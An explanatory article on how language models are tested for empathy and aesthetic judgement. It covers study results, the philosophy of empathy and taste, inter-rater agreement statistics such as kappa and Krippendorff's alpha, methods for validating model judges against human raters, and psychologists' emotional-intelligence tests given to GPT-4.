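# Testing AI models for empathy and aesthetic judgement

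## What tests of empathy and aesthetic judgement try to measure

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage or answer a message. Most tests of these programs use problems with a checkable answer, such as exam questions or computer code. A smaller group of tests measures whether a model can tell what a person feels and reply in a way that helps, or whether it can tell a good story or photograph from a poor one. These abilities matter because more people are turning to chatbots for emotional support, and because developers often use one model to grade the output of another.

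The tests put models in three roles. Suppose someone writes that their cat of three years has gone missing. As a test-taker, the model names the emotion the writer feels, usually by choosing from a list. As a responder, it writes back. As a judge, it rates someone else's reply, such as the stock "I'm sorry, you must be very upset". The same roles apply to fiction, where a model can pick the better of two endings, write a story, or grade one.

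The evidence so far is mostly against the idea that one ability lies behind all three. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in Chinese and English with 480 items, drawing on a theory that divides emotional intelligence into perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. Some items had a fixed right answer. For open conversation, the researchers compared the models' replies in pairs and turned the results into Elo scores, where the gap between two models' scores gives an expected win rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second on the fixed-answer items in both languages, but eighth in English conversation and last in Chinese conversation. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came sixth on the English fixed-answer items and first in English conversation. In direct comparisons of the two models' English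 conversation, GPT-5 won 1.43% of those that did not end in a draw.

One of the Chinese conversations shows a possible reason. A woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, ByteDance's model, picked up on that comparison and the hurt in it. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Still, the published scores don't show that being good at naming emotions makes a model worse at replying. The rank correlation between the two parts of the test is about −0.3 in each language, which with nine models is indistinguishable from no relation.

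In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) examined this gap in the internal activity of a much smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions, and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right on 63.6% of new examples, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that saw only which words the text contained and 10% for guessing. The model then answered 200 messages. Its internal activity for the replies pointed towards the user's emotion about half as strongly as its activity for the messages did (a mean cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, of 0.125 against 0.239). The drop was largest for furious and angry users, which is not obviously a fault, since a good reply to a furious person is often calm.

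Writing stories and judging them are also separate abilities. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from five recent models, and had people rate them without knowing who wrote what. On a five-point scale, readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. An open-source model that rated the same stories gave the human ones 4.90 on average and every machine story exactly 5, so its ratings could not rank the machine stories against each other. Its ratings of the human stories correlated only weakly with the readers' ratings on creativity, and not at all on surprise.

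That study used one judge and five different writers, so it compares systems more than roles. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares writing and judging within the same model families. Models at successive stages of training wrote very short stories, then were shown pairs of stories, and the study recorded the probability each model gave to A or B as the more creative. Later training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. *QUIET* (2026) argues that selecting the best continuation of a story is also different from writing one, so a model that selects well may still write poorly.

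### Kinds of empathy

"Empathy" covers several things that can occur separately. The word comes from aesthetics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 to translate *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), a term German writers had used to explain how people find beauty in objects.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, by any means. A doctor who infers from a diagnosis of depression that a patient is sad shows cognitive empathy, even if the doctor feels nothing. Shared feeling means having a similar emotion to another person while remaining aware that it is about them. Psychologists call it emotional contagion when that awareness is missing, as when panic spreads through a crowd. Concern, also called sympathy or compassion, is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting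 their distress to end, which does not require feeling what they feel. Perceived empathy is how understanding and caring a reader or recipient finds a reply, whatever the writer's inner state.

Studies use terms for empathy differently. Psychologists usually use "affective empathy" to mean shared feeling, but Bollepally and colleagues use it to mean producing a fitting reply, which a model can do whether or not it feels anything.

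A written test can measure cognitive empathy fairly directly, provided somebody knows the right answer. It can also measure perceived empathy, by asking people how empathic they find a reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) sets aside empathy as a trait and studies only how words may make someone feel understood. Perceived empathy therefore depends partly on wording, which can follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the language of 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. A single sequence of tactics fitted between 83% and 90% of the AI replies. The paper suggests that this template is one reason people rate such replies so highly.

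Concern is harder to measure because it is a motive. Raters can score a sentence that expresses concern, but they cannot see whether concern motivated it.

Tests cannot measure whether a model shares another's feelings, though some researchers have tried to. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models did well on tests of cognitive empathy but scored far below people on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks respondents to rate statements about their own emotional reactions. The paper interprets the gap as a lack of affective empathy. But such a questionnaire relies on respondents having feelings and reporting them truthfully. A developer can train a model to claim or deny having feelings, so neither a low score nor a high one is good evidence of whether it has them.

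This is a form of the philosophical problem of other minds. One traditional answer is an argument from analogy. Another person winces, I wince when I am in pain, and the other person resembles me in the relevant ways, so they are probably in pain. The resemblance seems safe to assume between people, but it is disputed for a program that learned to write from human descriptions of emotion, because the program might produce the same sentences whether or not it felt anything. Examining the model's internals does not obviously settle the question. The classifier in the Llama study shows that the model carries information about the user's emotion, which is compatible with the model feeling something or nothing. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) assumes that AI lacks emotional experience, but its experiments do not depend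 on that assumption, since they measured how people responded to the replies.

### Aesthetic judgement

An aesthetic judgement is a verdict on the artistic or sensory quality of a work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) follows Immanuel Kant in holding that such a judgement rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, but that the person making it also claims to be correct. This claim to correctness separates aesthetic judgement from mere liking. One person can enjoy a sweet wine and another not enjoy it without either being mistaken, but on this view someone who gets nothing from Shakespeare's sonnets is missing something.

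The first mark seems hard for machines to meet, for the reasons just given. But people also make aesthetic judgements on authority, or by induction from past cases, and these judgements rest indirectly on what somebody once felt. A model that learned from human judgements could be in a similar position, and researchers can test its judgements without settling more than that.

Technical competence is a different quality, since a photograph can be sharp, well exposed and dull, and a story can be fluent and pointless. Originality is also distinct from quality, but the two are easy to confuse because "creativity" tends to mean both. Tutone and colleagues computed the Creativity Index, which rises with the share of a story's words that fall outside phrases found in a huge collection of web text. It had almost no correlation (0.07) with readers' ratings of creativity. A page of random words would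 score very high on the index. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) therefore split a story's creativity into novelty, value, adherence and resonance, and had 115 readers judge each separately.

### Whose verdict counts

If an aesthetic judgement can be wrong, someone must be able to tell that it is. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic proposal for who that should be in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume thinks nobody consistently accepts the argument that every feeling about a work is right because it refers to nothing beyond itself. He says that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. For Hume, the people best placed to judge have good sense, delicacy of feeling, long practice in the art, a wide stock of comparisons, and no prejudice. Their "joint verdict" is his standard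 of taste.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. The key supports the experts' judgement without relying on their word, and a tester would want the same kind of evidence. For a new short story, there usually isn't any. Hume's substitutes are established models of good writing and the survival of admired works across centuries, but a researcher with 200 new stories can't wait to see which ones survive.

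On this account, average readers are an unreliable standard. Many lack practice, and Hume warns that a florid, superficial kind of beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. He advises reading a work more than once, and the study by Sathya and colleagues offers some modern support for this. Asking readers to reflect substantially changed both their ratings and how much they agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further than Hume, stating that correctness in matters of beauty is "not hostage to what most people like".

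Popular response still matters in Hume's account, because he derives his rules of art from what has pleased people in all countries and ages. He also concedes that qualified critics will differ blamelessly because of temperament and the customs of their time and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty. Where readers differ in this way, a test is wrong to require a single right answer, whoever supplies it. Someone must also decide who counts as a qualified critic. Hume calls this a question of fact, open to evidence and argument, so a study that recruits "experts" should give its readers some evidence of their expertise.

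The same issue arises for emotion. A reference answer, the verdict against which researchers score a model, can come from:

- a theory that links kinds of situation to kinds of feeling
- experts, who write the items or rate the replies
- crowds of paid or volunteer raters
- the person concerned, who had the feeling or received the reply
- other models

These sources can disagree. In one of Lv and colleagues' scenarios, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, but the answer key gives aversion or dissatisfaction. The key may well be right, but nobody can check by asking the junior colleague, who is fictional.

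Experts may be no better than crowdworkers at predicting how the recipients of supportive replies would rate them. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from people who had sought support and received the replies. Crowdworkers' ratings matched the recipients' better than experts' did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.33 against 0.11. They caution that crowdworkers and recipients may agree simply because both rate generously. Even so, a tester has reason to prefer the recipient's rating on whether a reply was comforting, and an expert's on whether it followed good counselling practice. Fiction has no exact counterpart to the recipient, because an author has no special authority over whether the story is good.

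### Four questions about validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting tests of language models and found that 53.4% offered any such evidence. Four questions cover most of what a reader needs to ask about a test's validity.

A test should sample all the important parts of the quality it measures. In the test by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly named openly expressed emotions in English 60.28% of the time, but hidden ones only 31.94% of the time. A test with only openly expressed emotions would have overstated the model's ability to recognise emotions.

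In psychology, a test has convergent validity if its scores track other measures of the same quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this idea, and its counterpart described below, to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The Creativity Index lacks convergent validity, at least when compared with readers' ratings. A low correlation could mean that either measure is flawed, or that the two are based on different definitions of the quality.

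Discriminant validity is the extent to which a test's results differ from those of tests that measure other things. It is probably the most important property to check in tests of emotional skill, since a long verbal problem about feelings also tests reading. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared the rankings. The rankings from one well-known test of social bias were closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from the other bias tests. Scales within a single questionnaire can also fail to measure different things. Kumar and colleagues found that expert ratings on eight of nine scales of perceived empathy, including "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted", overlapped so much that the scales were largely redundant.

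Higher ratings for an AI's replies may not predict that people will choose the AI over a human. In the first of Wenger and colleagues' experiments, 152 people read distressing scenarios, imagined themselves in them, and chose between a reply from a human and one from an AI, knowing which was which. They chose the human 57.1% of the time, even though they rated the AI replies clearly higher.

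## How agreement between raters is measured and what disagreement means

Most tests of empathy and taste score a model against human ratings, so the model's score depends partly on how much the raters agree. If two readers often disagree about whether a story is good, a model that disagrees with one of them may be no worse a judge than the other. Researchers therefore need to measure agreement between the raters before they compare a model with them.

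### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two editors read the same 100 stories and mark each one as a pass or a fail. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of stories on which they give the same verdict. But two people who decided by flipping coins would also agree about half the time. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

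The numerator is the editors' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. Expected agreement depends on how often each editor passes a story. Suppose that out of 100 stories, both editors pass 40, both fail 30, and they split on the other 30, with each editor passing 15 of those. Each editor has passed 55 stories. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a story 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.505. Observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39.

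In another batch, nearly every story is competent. Both editors pass 85 stories, both fail 1, and they disagree on 14, with each editor passing 7 that the other fails. Raw agreement rises to 86%, but kappa falls to about 0.05.

| | Balanced batch | Skewed batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pass | 40 | 85 |
| Both fail | 30 | 1 |
| Only the first editor passes | 15 | 7 |
| Only the second editor passes | 15 | 7 |
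| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Expected agreement | 0.505 | 0.853 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.05 |

In the skewed batch, each editor passes 92 of the 100 stories and fails eight, but they both fail only one of the same stories. They agree on 86 stories in total. Two editors who each passed 92 stories at random would agree on about 85, so the actual agreement is less than one story above chance. The 86% figure is high mostly because both editors pass nearly every story.

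A batch with so few weak stories is a poor test of whether the editors can spot them, so this result doesn't prove that they are bad judges. The result is also fragile, because kappa would have been 0.27 if the editors had agreed on just two more fails.

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data to split the shared verdicts evenly between yes and no, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

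Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each verdict separately. For fails, this is twice the number of shared fails divided by the total number of fails the two raters gave. In the skewed batch that is 2/16, or 0.125, while the figure for passes is 0.92. They also discuss an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of skew by doubling observed agreement and subtracting 1. For the skewed batch this gives 0.72, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted the editors to find weak stories. They present these figures as an aid to reading kappa, not a replacement for it, and warn that the usual labels for kappa values, such as "fair" or "good", rest on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs.

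Skew matters in this field because raters are often generous and current models rarely write an obviously incompetent sentence. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the open-source model gave every machine story a 5. A judge that gives every story the same rating has a kappa of exactly 0 with any reader whose ratings vary, no matter how often that reader gives the same rating.

### Scales, missing ratings and numerical scores

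On a five-point scale, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account. In the most common version, quadratic weighting, each disagreement counts by the square of the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

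In a hypothetical example, two pairs of editors rate 100 stories from 1 to 3. Each pair agrees on 60 stories, 20 at each point of the scale. Anna and Ben's 40 disagreements are all one point wide, spread evenly over the four possible combinations. Carla and Dev's 40 are all between 1 and 3, half in each direction. Plain kappa is nearly the same for both pairs, at 0.39 and 0.38. Weighted kappa, calculated here from the squared gaps between ratings, is very different. Anna and Ben's average squared gap is 0.4, against 1.2 expected by chance, so their weighted kappa is 0.67. For Carla and Dev both figures are 1.6, so their weighted kappa is 0. Squaring the gaps assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which may not be how raters use it.

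Cohen's kappa also needs two raters who have both judged every item. Crowdsourced data seldom look like that, since dozens of people may each rate a handful of stories. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement comes from comparing ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement comes from comparing ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to weight disagreements. All mismatches count equally for unordered categories such as emotions, while larger gaps count more on an ordered scale. Alpha is 0.40 and 0.05 for the two batches of stories above, so it is as sensitive to skew as kappa.

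For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions, which can give quite different results. Suppose one reader scores every story exactly one point higher than another reader does. They rank the stories identically, and a "consistency" version gives them a perfect score, but an "absolute agreement" version does not. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, suggest that consistency is enough for identifying the highest-rated and lowest-rated items, but that a fixed cut-off score requires absolute agreement.

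### Why averages are more reliable than raters

An intraclass correlation can describe either a single rater or the average of several, and the two figures can be far apart. Think of each rating as a part that all raters share plus a part peculiar to that rater on that occasion. Let r be the shared part's fraction of the variance, which is also the correlation to expect between two raters. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone but divides the variance of the peculiar part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

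reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and ten raters, this is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. Raters who barely agree can still produce a fairly dependable average.

The formula also gives a human ceiling, the highest correlation with the average human rating that a model can be expected to reach given the raters' disagreement. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, here about 0.85. Even a model that predicted the shared part perfectly would not match the average perfectly, because the average still contains some of the peculiar part. An eleventh human rater would correlate with the average of the other ten at only about 0.38, so a model that scores 0.60 is well below the ceiling but well above a typical person. The ceiling applies only if the model doesn't share the raters' peculiarities, so a model trained on these same people's ratings could exceed it.

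A study that reports only the reliability of its average ratings has not shown that its raters agreed, because an average can be reliable when individuals agree only weakly. With 76 raters, reliability reaches 0.95 even though any two of them still correlate at the same r of 0.2. Many psychology studies report Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's), which measures the reliability of the average. Kramer and colleagues object to using it as a measure of agreement because it rises with the number of raters even when their agreement stays fixed. They cite work on facial attractiveness in which alpha was 0.95 although private taste may have mattered as much as shared taste.

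### Why raters disagree

A low kappa or alpha shows that raters disagree, but not why. Some raters are tired or rushing, and would give a different answer if they saw the same item again. Researchers can check for this by having people rate some items twice. Raters whose answers change between the two ratings cannot be expected to agree closely with other raters.

A vague question produces a different pattern because raters can interpret it in more than one way. Asked whether a reply is "empathic", one rater may look for warmth and another for an accurate grasp of the problem, yet both could give the same ratings again a week later. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) separates disagreement from reliability because a rater can be consistent whatever view they take. If the disagreement comes from the wording of the question, a clearer definition and a few worked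 examples should bring the ratings together.

Differences in training can also lead careful raters to disagree. A counsellor may mark down a comforting reply because it closes off the conversation, while an untrained reader finds it kind. In such cases, researchers would expect more agreement within each group than between groups.

Real differences of taste or culture should remain after all of these checks, and there is good evidence that some disagreement persists. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises work by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski on a task that looks fairly objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement remained as they collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. The same review cites evidence that people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive.

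But not every stable difference between raters follows a social group. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies the unstated links, such as cause or contrast, that readers infer between pieces of text. It notes that researchers have not linked differences in these readings to demographics. Some disagreement also comes from misreading. One way to find it, described in the paper, is to have people explain their labels and then check which explanations are valid.

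*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that raters differed in how often they used each label overall, which suggests that ambiguous items were not the only source of disagreement. These differences could reflect real differences of opinion, or only that some raters are stricter than others.

### Averaging, adjudication and keeping every label

How a researcher should handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Averaging works well when raters are careless, because random errors tend to cancel out. It also gives each item a single score, which makes it easy to rank stories or train a model. But averaging hides divided opinion. If half the readers give an experimental story a 5 and the other half give it a 1, its average is 3, the same as a story that everyone finds passable.

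In expert adjudication, specialists discuss the disputed items or a senior one decides. This is sensible for questions such as whether a supportive reply contained unsafe advice, because a minority of raters may have noticed something the rest missed, and a majority vote would overrule them. It can also correct a misreading, whereas averaging would only reduce its effect. Adjudication is much less convincing for taste. Two good critics may still differ after a long discussion, and a forced verdict could depend more on who argued better than on the story, while usually erasing the record of their disagreement.

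A growing body of research argues for keeping every rater's label. Barbara Plank calls the differences between labels "human label variation", to avoid implying that they are errors. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had argued earlier that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Researchers call the view that differing judgements belong in the data perspectivism, but they define its "weak" and "strong" forms differently. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses "weak" for approaches that still end in a single label and "strong" for those that keep the full distribution of labels. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, the weak form already keeps the separate labels, and the strong form also uses them to train and evaluate models.

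Keeping each rater's label lets researchers score a model on how well it predicts the split between raters. If six of ten readers pass a story and four fail it, a model that gives the story a 60% chance of a pass and one that gives it 90% both match the majority vote. Some recent competitions instead use Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. The first model then gets a perfect 0 and the second gets 0.6, because it is 0.3 too high on passes and 0.3 too low on fails.

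The drawback of keeping every label is that it preserves mistakes along with opinions. Estimating a 60–40 split also takes many raters per item, and three raters cannot produce one. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is all signal or all noise, which seems right for stories and supportive replies. Keeping the separate labels at first is also practical, because a researcher can average them later but cannot recover them from an average.

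### When a model can replace human raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now use a model judge instead. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. They gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where available, and compared the models' judgements with the human ones. They measured agreement using kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, for graded scales.

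OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, had an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50. Its kappa ranged from 0.84 for spotting which of two answers followed an instruction to −0.24 for judging whether a chatbot's reply was safe. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a reply was, which is probably the closest thing in the collection to an aesthetic judgement. Models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more with people's ratings of human writing than of machine writing. Both comparisons are between different datasets, whose tasks may differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

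Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper bound on the scores for each dataset that had several raters per item. They repeatedly drew one person's rating for each item and measured how well these ratings matched the combined ratings.

| What people rated | GPT-4o's correlation with people | Estimated upper bound | Krippendorff's alpha between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility of replies in written dialogues (Dailydialog) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
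| Machine-written recipes (Recipe-generation) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Chat replies (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Chat replies (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Summaries of news articles (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o exceeded the bound on recipes. This is possible because the method estimates how well a typical person matches the group, and a model can do better than a typical person. In the earlier example of ten raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.2, this method would give a bound of about 0.53, compared with a Spearman-Brown ceiling of 0.85.

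Having few raters causes the opposite problem, because each person's rating is part of the average it is compared with. Even three people rating at random would produce a bound of about 0.58. The bounds for Topical Chat and NewsRoom are close to that, and alpha also shows that people hardly agreed on either. GPT-4o's low score on Topical Chat may therefore be due more to the ratings than to the model.

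JUDGE-BENCH measures agreement but gives no rule for deciding how much is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items that they have all rated. It works as follows:

1. Set one human rater aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the absent rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
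3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

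The allowance can change the result. Suppose that over 100 stories the model comes closer on 20, the absent rater comes closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the model's figure is 0.75 and the rater's is 0.80. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the model wins the comparison even though the person did slightly better. With the crowdworker allowance of 0.1, the same result is not significant and the model loses. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed nearly everywhere with an allowance above 0.3, and that nearly all failed below 0.05. A pass means that the model is good enough given what it saves, by a standard that depends on the allowance the researcher chooses.

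They applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. In one dataset, experts had assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o and its smaller version passed overall, each beating three of the four experts. When the ten qualities were tested separately, all the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the others. According to the paper, the difficult qualities often called for more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

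Skewed ratings are a problem for this test too. In a dataset of news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. The small model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores and passed the test for that quality, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The paper offers a correction that gives more weight to the rarer scores. Calderon and colleagues also ask researchers to report how well the human raters agreed, because weak raters can make a model look good.

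The alt-test also requires the same people to rate many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, a model passes if the swap reliably raises disagreement by less than 10%. If people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement after the swap must stay below 0.66, which means alpha must stay above 0.34.

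The researchers tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results depended more on the task than on the model. With the standard prompt, every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a set about persuasion. High agreement among people did not guarantee that models would pass. On a dataset about loneliness, people's alpha was 0.90, but no model kept alpha above 0.61.

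One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but stories and supportive replies have no such labels. If a model and its human raters share a bias, such as a preference for florid prose, neither test can detect it.

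Passing the test also means little when human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between machine-made outputs were below that threshold, including one set of images with an alpha of 0.12 and one set of videos with an alpha of 0.04.

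In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the model raised agreement. That is an improvement if the human raters differed through carelessness, but if they differed in taste, the model may only be matching the majority. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a model for making ratings too uniform, and another that tests each group of raters separately. They tried the separate tests on ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies were, with 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all raters pooled, but of these only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

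## Human tests of emotional intelligence given to language models

Psychologists measured emotional skill in people long before language models existed. Their tests come with answer keys and records of how people scored, so a researcher can give one to a model and compare its score with a human average without recruiting raters.

### The four-branch model and its answer keys

Many of these tests follow, or stay close to, a theory by the psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso. They treat emotional intelligence as a set of mental abilities with four branches:

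- perceiving emotions, for example in faces and pictures
- using emotions to help thinking, such as knowing which mood suits a task
- understanding emotions, including their causes, how they blend and how one leads to another
- managing emotions, both one's own and other people's

The answer key can be based on consensus, meaning the right answer is the one people typically give. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) explain that most such tests work this way. The drawback is that someone who notices something most people miss will lose points for it.

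Correct answers can also come from expert opinion. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts used experts to score the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), in which people choose the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation. Their online supplement, *ASSESSING EI*, gives the experts' average rating of each action and the share of experts who chose it. The two don't always match. In one item, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing a piece of equipment to malfunction. Half the experts chose explaining that it wasn't his fault, and half chose ignoring the accusation. None chose learning more about the equipment, yet that option has by far the highest average rating. Unless this is a misprint, the right answer depends on whether the experts were asked to rate the actions or to choose one.

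MacCann and Roberts based the scoring key for a companion test, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), on the theory that emotions depend on how people appraise events. *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* (Roseman, Spindel and Jose, 1990) set out an early version of this theory. In one STEU item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose what he is most likely to feel: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The 1990 version leads to the answer by elimination. The departure suits Alfonso, which rules out regret and sadness. Hope applies to uncertain outcomes, and the supervisor has already left. Joy comes from getting something one wanted, whereas relief comes from escaping something one wanted to avoid. Alfonso has escaped an unpleasant boss, so the answer is relief.

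A real Alfonso might still feel joy, perhaps because he wanted the supervisor's job. The test doesn't allow for that, even though the theory predicts that people who appraise an event differently will feel different emotions. The theory is also unsettled. When Roseman and colleagues asked people to recall real emotional episodes, the answers supported many of its predictions and led the researchers to revise others.

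The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) has a section on managing other people's emotions at work, with a key based on a theory of conflict management. In one item, a colleague you like tells you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. He starts crying, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You can:

- (a) listen until he has calmed down a bit, at the risk of being late
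- (b) cancel the meeting, take him for coffee and offer to help
- (c) apologise, say the meeting is extremely important and suggest talking another day
- (d) bring him to the meeting to plan the handover
- (e) cancel the meeting and start on the handover at once

The five options represent five styles of handling conflict: accommodation, collaboration, compromise, competing and avoidance. The theory specifies when each one is suitable. Option (b) reads as accommodation, which fits best when little is at stake for you. Option (a) reads as a compromise, which fits when both sides have a real claim and there is no time to satisfy both fully. The colleague's distress and the meeting both matter here, so (a) is probably the answer scored as correct. Each style is correct in four of the 20 items, so always choosing to accommodate would score 20%, the score expected from guessing.

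### GPT-4 on the standard test

Vzorin and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, the standard test of the four branches. They left out the two sections on perceiving emotions because the model could not yet handle images well. They used the Russian version because they thought the model was less likely to have seen its answers, and asked every question three times in separate chats.

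The test has a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4 scored between 117 and 128 for understanding emotions, between 103 and 110 for managing them, and between 85 and 88 for using them. Its answers in the two sections on using emotions were also the least stable, changing between runs on 40% of the questions. The researchers suggest that using emotions relies on personal experience that people seldom put into writing.

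They also asked GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers. Nineteen of those answers were correct, but two psychologists classed the explanations for five of the 19 as meaningless. In one question, a woman feels ashamed and then worthless, and the test-taker picks what she feels next. GPT-4 picked "ashamed", explaining that this word best described someone who had been feeling ashamed. The study is mainly of historical interest because it used three runs of a model that is now several generations old, but it showed early on that a score on one branch could be a poor predictor of the score on another.

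### Six models on five tests

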